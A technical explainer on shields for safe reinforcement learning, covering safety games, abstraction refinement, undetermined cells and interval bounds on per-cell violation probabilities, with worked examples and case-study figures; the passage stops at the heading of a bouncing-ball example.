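# Probability estimates in place of yes/no safety verdicts for undetermined abstract states in shields

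## Why some abstract states stay undetermined, and what a probability can say about them

A shield is a program that restricts or overrides an agent's actions so that a safety requirement holds. The agent is usually a reinforcement learner, a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn reward, and it can try unsafe actions along the way, such as flying a drone into a wall. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article in Communications of the ACM, describes two ways of installing a shield. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of the actions allowed in the current state. A post-shield checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it if it is unsafe. Engineers compute both kinds from a model of the environment and a specification of what must never happen, without using the agent's reward.

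Computing a shield requires a verdict, for every state the agent might visit, on whether the agent can still avoid a safety violation from there. Real systems have too many states for this, often infinitely many, so the computation uses an abstraction that groups many concrete states into one cell (many papers say "abstract state"). Some cells then have no verdict. Shields usually treat these cells as unsafe. The alternative is to estimate the probability of a violation from such a cell and block the agent only if the estimate exceeds a threshold.

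### Safety games and cells

The verdicts come from a game between an agent and its environment. In each round, the agent picks an action, and the environment picks one of the outcomes the model allows for that action. The agent wins if play never reaches an unsafe state. The winning region is the set of states from which the agent can win whatever the environment does.

An algorithm finds the winning region by working backwards. It starts with the set of unsafe states and repeatedly adds every state where, whatever the agent does, the environment can respond with a move into the set. When a pass adds nothing, the states outside the set are the winning region. The running time is linear in the size of the game graph. In each winning state, the shield allows every action whose outcomes all stay in the region. No shield with the same guarantee can allow more on that model. A shield's permissiveness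 is how many actions or policies it leaves untouched.

The overview article uses the example of a drone on a grid where squares 5A and 5B are a building. From square 4A, flying north takes the drone to 4B, or into 5B if the wind pushes it sideways. Flying east takes it into the building regardless of the wind. In the game, the environment controls the wind and can force a crash from 4A, so 4A lies outside the winning region.

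Computing a shield is easy for a grid of a few dozen squares but hard for a drone with real-valued positions and speeds, so the drone's states are grouped into cells. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) uses the most common kind of abstraction, a rectangular grid over a continuous state space. Its rule for cells has the same form as the rule for states. One cell leads to another under an action if at least one concrete state in the first can reach the second in one step. A cell is safe if it contains only permitted states and at least one action leads only to safe cells. A strategy that is safe for the cells is then safe for every concrete state inside them, but the concrete system may have a safe strategy even when the grid has none.

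### Must, may, and the cells in between

The converse fails because a cell does not determine which concrete state the system is in. When a cell contains both good and bad states, the result depends on which player chooses the concrete state.

Jacobs, Könighofer and colleagues (2016), in *The Second Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2015)*, describe two computations for a tool called Simple BDD Solver 2. The cautious computation, "must", lets the environment choose the hidden details, so the agent can force play from one cell into another only if it can do so for every value of those details. The optimistic computation, "may", lets the agent choose, so one favourable value is enough. The tool repeats each computation until its result stops changing. The cautious computation produces a set of cells from which the agent certainly wins. The optimistic one produces a larger set, outside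 which the agent certainly loses. The true winning region lies between the two sets. Each cell is therefore classed as winning, losing or, if only the optimistic computation keeps it, unknown. A cell that is still unknown when refinement stops is called undetermined.

The need for a third verdict predates the competition. A conventional abstraction errs in only one direction, so it can show that one player wins but never that the other does. In *Three-Valued Abstractions of Games*, de Alfaro, Godefroid and Jagadeesan defined abstract games that support proofs in both directions and leave the remaining cases "unknown". In 2007, Luca de Alfaro and Pritam Roy turned the idea into a refinement algorithm that later tools adapted.

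Refinement means splitting cells so that the abstraction becomes more precise. Neis (2008), in *Solving Games Via Three-Valued Abstraction Refinement*, writes out the version for safety games. Each round goes as follows:

1. Compute the must-winning and the may-winning cells.
2. Stop with "no" if no initial cell is may-winning, and with "yes" if an initial cell is must-winning.
3. Otherwise pick an unknown cell from which the opponent might reach the losing cells in one step.
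4. Cut it in two. One part holds exactly the concrete states from which the opponent can force that step, and the other part holds the rest. Then start again.

The cut always falls at the edge of the unknown area, because a cell deep inside has only unknown neighbours and splitting it would settle nothing yet. Simple BDD Solver 2 works at the opposite edge, between winning and unknown, so every round enlarges the proven winning set. *AbsSynthe* (Brenguier, Pérez and colleagues, 2014) describes a tool for circuits that approximates the set of states from which the environment can win. The tool computes one set that is too small and one that is too large, with the true set in between, and adds one more of the circuit's memory bits to the abstraction each round to refine it.

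Some undetermined cells contain both safe and unsafe states, but a cell can also stay undetermined when every state in it is safe. Its states may need different actions, while the grid's rule requires one action that works for all of them. Or its neighbours may be undetermined, which can leave the cell undetermined too. *Predicate Abstraction for Reactive Synthesis*, by Walker and Ryzhyk, adds a cause unrelated to the cell itself. The exact must and may computations take so much computing time that their program uses approximations, which produce part of the unknown area. Splitting cells further would not help there, so a second kind of refinement makes the calculation more precise and leaves the cells unchanged. Since "undetermined" describes the state of a proof, a probability for the cell has to be based on other information.

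### Why refinement stops early

Brorholt and colleagues note that nobody can in general compute a safety strategy for a system with an infinite state space, which is why they use a grid. According to Neis, the refinement loop must end if some finite partition of the state space is closed under the operations that the algorithm uses. Timed games meet this condition, but many systems with continuous motion have no such guarantee, and the loop may keep splitting the state space forever.

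On a finite system, AbsSynthe needs at most one refinement round per memory bit, after which the abstraction is the full game. This guarantee helps little, because a circuit describes its game very compactly, and solving the game is complete for exponential time when the input is the circuit. Brenguier and colleagues gave each run 500 seconds. Fewer than 30 of their 534 benchmarks remained unsolved, and in the vast majority of cases the plain algorithm without any abstraction performed best. Abstraction helped on a family of counter circuits, which have very many reachable states but a simple winning strategy. In the competition a year later, the limit was 3,600 seconds on machines with 32 gigabytes of memory. Simple BDD Solver 2, which has a refinement loop, solved 195 of 250 instances, ten more than the same solver without the loop and more than any other single-threaded entry. Thirty instances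 were not solved by any single-threaded entry.

Grids run out of memory more predictably. Halving the side length of the cells in a d-dimensional grid multiplies the number of cells by 2^d. A grid over six state variables, with a hundred intervals for each, has a trillion cells.

Abstract states can also stay undetermined for a reason unrelated to resources. The competition tools check only whether the agent can win from the initial states, and they stop once they have the answer. Jacobs and colleagues point out that the other states then need no classification. But a shield has to respond in whatever cell a learning agent reaches as it explores. A refinement run can therefore settle the initial states and still leave undetermined cells that the agent may enter.

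### What the cautious default costs

The algorithm in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) disables every action that, according to the abstraction, may lead to an error state. This preserves the safety guarantee but restricts the agent's freedom, and Brorholt and colleagues give a small example in which the agent has no freedom left.

A point circles the origin at a constant distance, with a disc-shaped obstacle in the middle. The system has a single dummy action, and every point that starts outside the disc stays outside it. A grid of square cells with side 1 covers the square from −2 to 2 in each direction, and cells that touch the disc are marked unsafe. Some cell next to them contains a point that will land in an unsafe cell at the next step, so that cell is marked unsafe too. Repeating this step marks all sixteen cells unsafe, which leaves no shield even though every point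 outside the disc is safe. The cells that never touched the disc are the fully safe kind of undetermined cell. Brorholt and colleagues note that finer cells could still fix this example, but they instead describe the point by angle and distance. Cell borders then run parallel to the motion, so no more cells become unsafe after the first marking.

Choosing better cells is therefore one way to deal with an undetermined cell, and often the best. But it requires some insight into the system, or at least a search for one, and neither may be available when a shield has to be deployed soon.

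Taking a worst-case view of risk can also reduce performance, even where the model is exact, with no cells to refine and no proof missing. In the overview article, a drone learns to deliver a package in a grid world where the wind displaces it with a probability of 5%. One shield permits no risk of a crash within 20 steps, and two others permit 3% and 5%. Under the zero-risk shield, the drone flies all the way around the building and ends with a lower reward. Under the other two, it passes between the buildings, only slightly farther from the walls than without a shield, and it also learns faster. In practice, this loss adds to the loss from undetermined cells, because a shield that treats those cells as unsafe usually takes the worst-case view as well.

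### Where a probability comes from

The drone experiment needed a probability distribution over the environment's behavior, which the safety game does not contain. Suppose that flying north from square 4A reaches 4B with probability p and the building with probability 1 − p. On average, the drone crashes in half of its attempts if p = 0.5, and in one of a thousand if p = 0.999. The safety game has the same arrows and the same verdict in both cases, because it specifies what the environment can do but not how often. No cell of the game, whatever its verdict, therefore has a violation probability until someone assigns the environment a distribution.

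In a Markov decision process (MDP), the agent picks an action, and the next state follows a probability distribution that depends on the current state and the action. Replacing the probabilities with free choices by the environment turns the MDP back into a game. *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (2024) describes an earlier shield whose designers deliberately dropped the transition probabilities from an MDP and allowed only actions with zero probability of ever reaching an unsafe state.

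An agent in an MDP follows a policy, a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random and possibly with an eye to the past. The violation probability is the chance of reaching an unsafe state, and it means nothing until one names the policy and the horizon, that is, the number of steps over which one counts. Two policies mark the extremes. V_min is the lowest violation probability that any policy can produce from a state, and V_max is the highest. For a horizon of h steps V_min obeys a simple recursion. It is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 in any other state when no steps remain. Otherwise

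V_min(s, h) = min over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V_min(s′, h − 1),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. V_max has "max" in place of "min". In square 4A with one step to go, flying east gives 1 and flying north gives 1 − p, so V_min is 1 − p.

If V_max is tiny, the agent can act freely. If V_min is large, no shield can keep the agent safe, and the mistake was made earlier. Between these cases, the risk depends on the agent's later actions. Shields with a risk threshold mostly use V_min, on the reasoning that the shield can always make the agent act carefully later. *TEMPEST* (2021), a tool that builds such shields, rates an action by the highest achievable probability of staying safe over the next k steps, which is one minus V_min computed after that action.

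According to the article, a finite horizon is preferable because anything that can happen with a small but constant probability at every step will happen eventually. Over an infinite horizon, most such risks become certainties, and the probabilistic shield ends up nearly as strict as the game. The same reasoning applies to undetermined cells.

With cells, two things are open in each round: the agent's action and the concrete state inside the cell. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) describes an abstraction that separates the two by assigning them to different players. Solving the resulting game gives a lower and an upper bound for both V_min and V_max, so each cell has four numbers. These intervals bound the cell's risk, but they are often wide. Giving a single number instead requires a further assumption about where in the cell the system is.

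### The sliding cart

A cart stands at some position x in the cell [2, 3). It slides forward once and falls off an edge if it reaches 3. The horizon is this one slide, during which the agent cannot act, so V_min and V_max are equal at every x.

If the slide is exactly 0.4, every cart at 2.6 or beyond falls and every other cart survives. The carts that fall are those between 2.6 and 3, which is 40% of the cell. The cautious computation therefore cannot classify the cell as winning, and the hopeful one cannot classify it as losing, so it stays undetermined.

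The refinement step that Neis describes would finish after cutting at 2.6, but a program that can only halve its cells would never finish. Its borders fall at 2.5, 2.75, 2.625 and so on, but never at 2.6, so after any number of rounds one undetermined cell still contains 2.6. After three rounds, that cell is [2.5, 2.625).

Now let the slide be random, uniform on [0, 0.4]. Up to x = 2.6 the risk is 0. Beyond that it is

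(x − 2.6) / 0.4,

which gives 0.25 at 2.7 and 0.75 at 2.9, and it approaches 1 at the edge. Averaged over all positions in the cell, the risk is 0.2.

If the random slide is treated as a game in which the environment can choose any slide up to 0.4, the losing states are still those from 2.6 on. A state is losing if the environment can force a fall from it, even if a fall is improbable when the slide is random. A cart at 2.61, for example, falls with probability 0.025. A scheme that gives probabilities only to undetermined cells would therefore treat this cart inconsistently. In the unrefined cell [2, 3), the cart would get an estimate. After an exact cut, it would be in a losing cell and the shield would always block it, although its risk has not changed. To be consistent, a designer would have to give probabilities to losing cells too, and then little would remain of the game's guarantee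 outside the cells it proved winning.

### Four readings of one cell's probability

So what is "the probability of this cell"? The cart has already produced 40%, 0.75 and 0.2, and these answer different questions.

The 0.75 at position 2.9 reflects randomness in the environment. It belongs to one concrete state, comes from the distribution of the slide, and does not depend on the cell. It is accurate only if that distribution is. If the floor is icier than the modeller believed and the slide is always 0.4, the risk at 2.6 is 1 instead of 0. The risk also depends on the horizon. If a cart at 2.0 keeps sliding, with each slide uniform on [0, 0.4], it cannot fall within two slides, but it falls within three with a probability of about 2% and within ten with a probability above 99%.

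The 40% is the share of concrete states in the cell that are bad. It involves no chance, because the fixed slide determines the outcome from every position. People who verify a system by sampling starting points compute a similar quantity. *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification* (2022) samples uniformly over the initial conditions and parameters, so the probability of drawing a bad trajectory is a volume in which each starting point is weighted by its own chance of going wrong. The cart's average of 0.2 is such a weighted volume, and it combines the first reading with the second. A simple simulation would estimate it by drawing x uniformly from the cell and a slide at random for each run, then taking the fraction of runs that end in a fall.

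Carts do not enter the cell at evenly spread positions, though, because the entry position depends on what the agent did before. A third reading is therefore the frequency under one policy. A policy that always stops at 2.3 never loses a cart, while one that always enters at 2.9 loses three out of four, and after five such visits the chance that none has fallen is about one in a thousand. Both policies use the same cell with the same average of 0.2, so a shield that accepts cells with an estimate below 0.25 would allow both.

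The average is useless for the second policy, and there is reason to expect policies like it. If the reward grows towards the edge, because the parcel lies there or because the short route runs along the wall, reinforcement learning will push even a non-hostile agent to 2.9 and keep it there as long as the shield allows it. Measuring how often falls occur under the agent's present policy gives an estimate for that policy only, and the policy changes as the agent learns, partly in response to the shield.

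The bound that holds for every policy is the highest risk anywhere in the cell. For [2, 3) this is practically 1, which is too high to be useful. For the leftover cell [2.5, 2.625) it is 0.0625, which a shield could act on without knowing how the cart got there. Refinement that stops early is still useful if the remaining cells are small enough.

Confidence in an estimate, the last of the four, describes the samples rather than the cart. Suppose an engineer simulates 1,000 slides from evenly drawn positions and counts 200 falls. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample average strays from the true one, puts the average risk between about 0.16 and 0.24 with 95% confidence. The 95% is the probability that this procedure yields an interval containing the true average. A million simulated slides would narrow the interval around 0.2, but the cart at 2.9 would still fall three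 times in four. *A Stability-Based Abstraction Framework for Reach-Avoid Control of Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2024) keeps probability and confidence separate. The noise distribution is unknown, so the method uses samples of the noise to compute an interval for each transition probability between cells. A separate number, β, limits the chance that any of these intervals is wrong. Each of 2N underlying bounds must hold with confidence 1 − β/2N, so the chances of error add up to at most β.

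"The cell is 95% safe" could mean that 95% of its states are safe, that each state has a 5% risk, that the last policy crashed in one visit out of twenty, or that a test at the 95% level found no problem. These readings are easy to confuse because each gives a number between 0 and 1 that a program can compare with a threshold. Only the second reading limits the risk of an agent that may enter the cell anywhere.

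### Work that comes close

No published method appears to carry out all three steps: refine a safety game, estimate violation probabilities for the cells still undetermined when refinement stops, and give those estimates to a shield. The closest is UniQQ, a verification tool that Zhi, Wang and colleagues present in *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024). It checks systems in which a trained neural network is the controller and noise disturbs its observations.

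UniQQ first tries to prove that the system always stays safe. It searches for a barrier certificate, a function of the state that is at most zero at the start, is positive in the unsafe states, and cannot be pushed above zero by any disturbance within the assumed range. If the search runs out of time, UniQQ looks for weaker functions that give lower and upper bounds on the probability of staying safe forever. The function used for the lower bound is never negative, is at least 1 in the unsafe states, and does not rise on average from one step to the next, so its value at a starting state is an upper limit on the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state from there. If the resulting bound on safety is below a preset level, UniQQ turns to finite horizons, where the bounds can be useful again.

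This procedure follows the right order, trying to prove safety first and computing probability bounds if the proof times out. But the network is fixed and the tool has no actions to block, so the result evaluates only one policy. The bounds also cover a given set of starting states, and the procedure involves no refined game or leftover cells.

Undetermined cells also appear in work that doesn't involve shields. *Temporal Logic Control for Stochastic Linear Systems using Abstraction Refinement* (2014) refines a probabilistic game and sorts its cells into yes, no and undecided. The undecided cells are those from which the controller could win if the player who picks the concrete state cooperated. A "yes" means success with probability 1, and undecided cells are left for further refinement without a probability estimate. *Formal Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process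 Regression* (2022) uses probability intervals to make a similar three-way division, and *Specification-Guided Verification and Abstraction Refinement of Mixed Monotone Stochastic Systems* (2019) uses the gap between best and worst case to decide which cells to split next.

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) uses a shield and probability intervals for agents that see their surroundings only through unreliable sensors. Its guarantees apply to the finite model. A continuous system would first have to be abstracted, and the abstraction error would have to enter the calculation as an extra term. The paper does not cover that step. Each line of work supplies part of the sequence, and joining the parts would mean carrying the abstraction error through to the shield's decision.

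## Interval bounds on the violation probability of each cell

Algorithms can rarely compute the exact maximum violation probability in a cell, which is the bound that holds for every policy, because a cell contains infinitely many states and a run from any of them passes through other cells. But they can compute a provable upper bound on this maximum and a provable lower bound on the minimum probability in the cell. These two bounds give each cell an interval, which a shield can compare with a threshold.

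Every cell has an interval, including those that a safety game would class as losing. A cell's risk therefore counts the same way before and after a cut, which removes the inconsistency over the cart at 2.61.

*Specification-Guided Verification and Abstraction Refinement of Mixed Monotone Stochastic Systems*, by Maxence Dutreix and Samuel Coogan, goes through the whole procedure for systems whose next state is a fixed function of the current state plus random noise, x′ = F(x) + w.

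### Bounding the moves between cells

Two states in the same cell can have different chances of moving to a neighbouring cell, so a single transition probability cannot describe the cell. An interval Markov chain gives a lower and an upper bound on the transition probability for each pair of cells. An interval MDP gives these bounds for each action.

Finding these bounds can require a numerical search over all states of a cell. Dutreix and Coogan avoid this search when the function F is mixed monotone, meaning that F(x) = g(x, x) for some function g that never decreases as its first argument grows and never increases as its second grows. For example, if F(x) = x₁ − x₂, then g(x, y) = x₁ − y₂. If a rectangular cell has lowest corner a and highest corner b, F maps all its states into the rectangle between g(a, b) and g(b, a), so finding this rectangle takes only two evaluations of g.

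The noise must be independent in each coordinate, symmetric, and single-peaked. The probability of landing in a target cell is then highest when the peak is as close to the target's centre as the rectangle of successors allows, and lowest when it is as far away as possible. Suppose a cell's successors before noise range from 1.0 to 1.4, the target is [2, 3], and the noise is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With noise added, a successor at 1.4 lands in the target with probability 0.219, and one at 1.0 with probability 0.136, so the transition interval is [0.136, 0.219]. In several dimensions, each bound is the product of the corresponding bounds for the separate coordinates.

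This calculation assumes that F and the noise distribution are known. Sampled data can replace that knowledge, as in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026), but the intervals then hold only with a stated confidence.

### From transition intervals to a violation probability

Lahijanian, Andersson and Belta (2015), in *Formal Verification and Synthesis for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, distinguish two ways to read an interval Markov chain. It can represent one unknown chain whose probabilities stay fixed for the whole run, or the probabilities can change within their intervals at every visit. They use the second reading, which suits cells because a run may return to a cell at a different state. An adversary chooses the probabilities at each visit. The upper bound comes from an adversary that maximizes the probability of a violation, and the lower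 bound from one that minimizes it.

Lahijanian and colleagues use an ordering rule to find each adversary's distribution without trying every permitted one. They rank the destinations from worst to best and give each its minimum probability. They then assign the remaining probability in ranked order, filling each destination up to its maximum before moving to the next. Reversing the ranking gives the other extreme.

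Take a cell with a single action and no limit on the horizon. One step leads to an unsafe state with a probability in [0.02, 0.10], to a region already proved safe with a probability in [0.85, 0.95], and back into the cell with a probability in [0, 0.08]. The minimum probabilities add up to 0.87, which leaves 0.13 to hand out. The unsafe state is the worst destination and takes 0.08 of it. The cell itself is next, since a run that returns there faces the danger again, and it takes the remaining 0.05. The worst distribution is therefore 0.10 to unsafe, 0.05 to the cell and 0.85 to safe. The upper bound U satisfies

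U = 0.10 + 0.05 · U, so U = 0.10 / 0.95 ≈ 0.105.

With the ranking reversed, the safe region receives 0.10 of the spare probability, the cell receives 0.03, and the unsafe state stays at its minimum of 0.02. The lower bound is 0.02 / 0.97 ≈ 0.021. Setting both the unsafe state and the cell to their maximums would give an upper bound of 0.10 / 0.92 ≈ 0.109, which is too high because it leaves only 0.82 for the safe region, less than its minimum.

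For a finite horizon, the calculation follows the earlier recursion for V_min and applies the ordering rule once per step. In this example, the interval is [0.02, 0.10] after one step and about [0.021, 0.105] after two. *Safety Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression* (2020) uses the same kind of recursion and makes the unsafe cell inescapable, so that a run that crashes and then returns to a safe cell does not count as safe. The ordering rule also works for finite models, and *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (2026) applies it in both directions to bound the values of the concrete states in an abstracted MDP.

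### The agent's choices and the adversary's

With several actions, the interval depends on who is choosing what. The adversary stands for missing knowledge about the state, while the agent, or a shield acting for it, controls the action. The bounds on V_min are

upper(c, h) = min over actions a, max over permitted P, of Σ P(c′) · upper(c′, h − 1)

lower(c, h) = min over actions a, min over permitted P, of Σ P(c′) · lower(c′, h − 1).

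For V_max, the agent maximises in both lines.

An abstraction looks less precise than it is when one interval covers both the agent's choice of policy and the uncertainty from the abstraction. In a four-state example by Lahijanian and colleagues, the probability of reaching a target within two steps, without entering a forbidden state, lies between 0.14 and 0.56 over all policies. Under the policy that maximizes the lower bound, it lies between 0.48 and 0.56. Most of the first interval's width comes from the agent's choice of policy, and splitting cells would not remove that part.

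*Abstraction-based Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Omega-Regular Objectives* (2020) computes policies that maximize the worst-case probability of meeting the specification. It computes optimistic policies only to judge how good these cautious ones are. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) proves that a policy translated from the interval MDP to the continuous system meets its specification there with a probability between the lower and upper values computed for it.

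Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker proposed game-based abstraction, the two-player method described earlier, for MDPs in 2006. The upper bound it gives can depend on which player moves first. Suppose a cell contains one state where the agent must steer left and another where it must steer right, and the wrong choice means a crash. If the agent moves first, the adversary can pick the state where that action is wrong, so the upper bound is 1. If the adversary must pick the state first, the agent can steer correctly, so the bound is 0. A shield that reads the exact state can use the second order, but a policy with one action per cell, as in an interval MDP, needs the first.

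The game also shows which abstract states to refine. *MeGARA* (2014), a method for a related class of models with random timing, splits the states where the strategies that give the lower and upper bounds differ. The bounds can differ only if there is at least one such state.

### Comparing the interval with a threshold

The decision threshold θ is the highest violation probability accepted for a single action in the current state. A cell is accepted if its upper bound is at most θ, rejected if its lower bound is above θ, and undecided otherwise. Lahijanian and colleagues use the same three classes for states that definitely satisfy, never satisfy or possibly satisfy a specification. Dutreix and Coogan note that a verdict of "accepted" or "rejected" applies to every concrete state in the cell.

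The cell from the example has the interval [0.021, 0.105]. A threshold of θ = 0.2 accepts it, 0.01 rejects it, and 0.05 leaves it undecided. Whether a cell is undecided therefore depends on the threshold, whereas the undetermined cells of a safety game are undetermined without any threshold. A cell with a wide interval can be decided if θ lies outside the interval, while a cell with a narrow one such as [0.049, 0.051] is still undecided at θ = 0.05. A precise abstraction can therefore leave more of the state space undecided than a crude one.

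The choice of threshold can also have a major influence on run time, as it did in the experiments in *Shepherding Hordes of Markov Chains* (Češka, Jansen and colleagues, 2019). *Shepherding Hordes* sorts large families of system designs by whether each design meets a probability threshold. It bounds the probability for a whole family at once and splits the family if the bounds do not show that all its designs meet the threshold or that all fail it.

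Splitting can settle the example cell at θ = 0.05. Suppose its left half is farther from the danger, and that a step from either half returns to each half with a probability in [0, 0.04]. The other intervals and the results are:

| | To unsafe | To safe | Violation probability | Verdict at θ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cell | [0.02, 0.10] | [0.85, 0.95] | [0.021, 0.105] | undecided |
| Left half | [0.02, 0.04] | [0.90, 0.95] | [0.021, 0.045] | accepted |
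| Right half | [0.06, 0.10] | [0.85, 0.90] | [0.061, 0.105] | rejected |

The agent may now enter the left half, and the shield has a proof for blocking the right half. If the risk rises from left to right, a horizontal cut leaves both halves with the original cell's range of risks, so both stay undecided. Even with well-placed cuts, some small cells usually contain part of the line where the risk crosses θ, so refinement shrinks the undecided area but does not remove it.

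### Which cells to split

The uncertainty in an undecided cell often comes from other cells. If the cell leads almost surely to a neighbour whose own violation probability has wide bounds, splitting the neighbour helps more than splitting the cell itself.

Lahijanian and colleagues prove that if no transition interval is wider than ε and no cell has more than N successors, the interval for a k-step property is at most ε(N + N² + … + Nᵏ) wide. One of their two methods splits cells until this maximum width falls below a chosen threshold. With five successors and ten steps, the sum is about 12 million, so a threshold of 0.05 would require transition intervals narrower than 0.000000005. The method is practical for properties that concern a single step. For longer horizons, they take the undecided cell with the widest result, find the cells it can reach, split the one with the widest transition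 interval, and recompute the bounds.

Dutreix and Coogan score cells by their effect on the result. From every undecided cell, their algorithm follows the possible paths in the best-case chain until a path becomes too improbable or reaches a region whose outcome is certain. Each cell met on the way gains

(probability of the path so far) × (upper bound − lower bound at that cell).

If a path reaches the example cell with probability 0.3, it adds 0.3 × 0.085 ≈ 0.025 to the cell's score. For specifications about long-run behavior, the scoring also targets transitions that may or may not exist, which have a lower bound of zero and a positive upper bound. One such transition can determine whether a group of cells is a trap. In the case study, the program takes every cell that scores more than 10% of the highest score and halves it along its longest side. It then recomputes the bounds and stops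 once the undecided cells make up less than a chosen share of the state space.

Checking whether a cell is worth splitting can take a lot of computation. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) refines cells in which a neural network's action probabilities vary too much. It first samples some states and splits the cell if the sampled range is already too wide. Otherwise, it computes the exact range with an optimisation solver.

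Splitting a cell can make the bounds worse. The upper bounds on moving into the two halves can add up to more than the old upper bound on moving into the whole cell, so the undecided area may grow for a round. Dutreix and Coogan argue that it still shrinks to zero in the limit if F is continuous.

*Effective Stochastic Automata Model Checking by Interval Abstraction (extended version)* (2026) describes a similar effect for systems with random timers. One timer runs out at a uniformly random time between 3 and 4, the other between 0 and 4. The first runs out before the second with probability 1/8. If the abstraction cuts the second timer's range at 2, the upper bound on this probability is 1/2. If it cuts at 1 and 3 instead, the bound rises to 3/4. The paper suggests that keeping all earlier cuts might prevent this in its setting, but does not prove that the error approaches zero as the intervals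 shrink.

### Case studies and run times

Dutreix and Coogan test their algorithm on a switch with two state variables and two stable resting points. One specification requires a probability of at least 80% that whenever the system enters a marked region, it stays there for at least two more steps, which amounts to a violation threshold of 0.2. The algorithm reached its target of less than 13% undecided area after 12 refinement steps, with 3,531 cells, in 1 hour 56 minutes on a desktop processor. They show the undecided area before refinement on a map but give no percentage for it. Their earlier method, which split every undecided cell in each round, left 21% of the area undecided after 11 steps and 2 hours 58 minutes. For a second specification, the new algorithm needed 13 steps, 4,845 cells and 3 hours 15 minutes to get below 10%.

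The cells cluster along the borders that matter for each specification, so the two final grids look very different even though the system is the same. A shield designer who changes the safety requirement will probably have to refine the grid again.

The 2015 case study is closer to the problem a shield has to solve. Lahijanian and colleagues looked for the states from which a linear system hits an obstacle in the next step with a probability below 0.05. They started from 16 cells and refined until no undecided cell had an interval wider than 0.05. This took 88 iterations and 4.8 hours and produced 310 cells. Most of the time went into numerical integrals for the transition bounds, a step for which Dutreix and Coogan have a shortcut. In a second study, the task was to choose among three actions to reach a destination without a collision, and refinement ended with 4,489 cells after 609 iterations.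 Abstraction and refinement together took about 367 hours, while computing the policy on the finished model took only 2.2 hours.

### Tighter bounds without more cells

Part of the interval's width comes from bounding each transition separately. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) gives an example with six cells and noise divided into five equally likely parts. If the noise falls in the fifth part, the system must land in cell 5 or cell 6, so the two cells together have a probability of at least 1/5. But neither cell is certain to be reached, so each has a lower bound of zero. The interval MDP therefore permits a distribution that gives both cells zero probability, which the real system cannot produce.

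Their alternative, a set-valued MDP, stores for each part of the noise the set of cells that the system might reach. The probability of the set is exact, and the adversary may choose only the cell within it. The worst-case violation probability for an action becomes

Σ over noise parts n of P(n) · (highest upper bound among the cells reachable under n).

Gracia and Lahijanian prove that this interval lies inside the one from the interval MDP when both use the same cells and the same division of the noise. Their experiments measure the average gap between the bounds on the probability of reaching a goal without entering a forbidden region. The times below include building the model and computing the controller.

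| System | Cells | Interval MDP: gap | Time | Set-valued MDP: gap | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, 2 variables | 901 | 0.156 | 0.9 min | 0.083 | 0.8 min |
| Vehicle, 2 variables | 5,626 | 0.048 | 19.3 min | 0.020 | 5.1 min |
| Vehicle, 3 variables | 27,001 | 0.497 | 13.3 min | 0.260 | 27.9 min |
| Heating of 4 rooms | 20,737 | 0.150 | 1.9 min | 0.021 | 7.4 min |

For the two-variable vehicle, with 901 cells, using sets instead of intervals roughly halves the gap. With more variables, sets are no longer faster, but their bounds remain much tighter. With three variables, a gap of 0.26 is still too wide for most thresholds a safety engineer would choose.

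### When the interval straddles the threshold

The interval, however wide, soundly bounds the violation probability of every concrete state in the cell, given the horizon and the model of the dynamics and noise. A bound on V_min also assumes that the agent acts to minimize this probability afterwards.

Without splitting, the example cell is undecided at θ = 0.05, but the shield still has to allow or block the action. A shield that uses the upper bound of 0.105 blocks it, and guarantees that no action it allows has a risk above θ. Lahijanian and colleagues likewise treat undecided states as failing when a larger specification depends on them. If the shield uses the lower bound of 0.021 instead, it allows the action. It then blocks only when the risk provably exceeds θ, so it never blocks an acceptable action.

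Gracia and Lahijanian simulated 1,000 runs of the three-variable vehicle from each of 100 starting cells. A run failed if it entered the forbidden region or never reached the goal. The interval MDP from the table gave bounds of 0.03 and 0.52 on the average probability of failure, and the simulated frequency was 0.12. In all their experiments, the simulated result was closer to the lower bound on failure. If a single cell had these average values, a shield that used the upper bound with θ = 0.2 would block it, although its risk is well within the limit. With θ = 0.05, a shield that used the lower bound would allow the cell at more than twice the permitted risk.

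The simulations support using the lower bound only for typical starting points. A learning agent may have a reason to seek the worst part of a cell, as with the cart whose reward grew towards the edge. In the example cell, such an agent could stay in the right half and face a risk of up to 0.105 on each visit. The upper bound is therefore the better default where reward and danger lie close together. The lower bound is easier to defend where a violation does little harm, or in a simulator, where some learning algorithms use optimistic bounds to encourage exploration.

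The choice of bound matters less when the intervals are narrower. If no undecided cell has an interval wider than d, a shield that uses the lower bound accepts no state with a risk above θ + d, and one that uses the upper bound blocks no state with a risk below θ − d. Refinement should therefore continue until d is small compared with θ. The 2015 case study stopped at d = 0.05 with a threshold of 0.05. At that width, using the upper bound could still block states with no risk, and using the lower bound could accept states with a risk of almost 0.10. A stopping rule based on the undecided area, such as the 13% in the switch example, limits how many states are affected but not how wide their intervals are.

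## A shield built from simulations and tested statistically: the bouncing ball

Interval bounds require a formula for the system's next state and a way to find its worst case over a whole cell. Many machines have no formula that an algorithm can handle, but they do have a simulator, because engineers need one to train the agent. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) builds the shield from the simulator. The method runs the simulator from a few points in every cell, records where the runs end, and solves the safety game as if no other moves existed. This gives no proof of safety, so the paper then tests the shield by statistical model checking, which simulates many runs to estimate or test a probability at a stated confidence level.

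The shield still gives a yes/no verdict for each cell. The only probability is a single number for the whole shield, produced at the end.

### The ball

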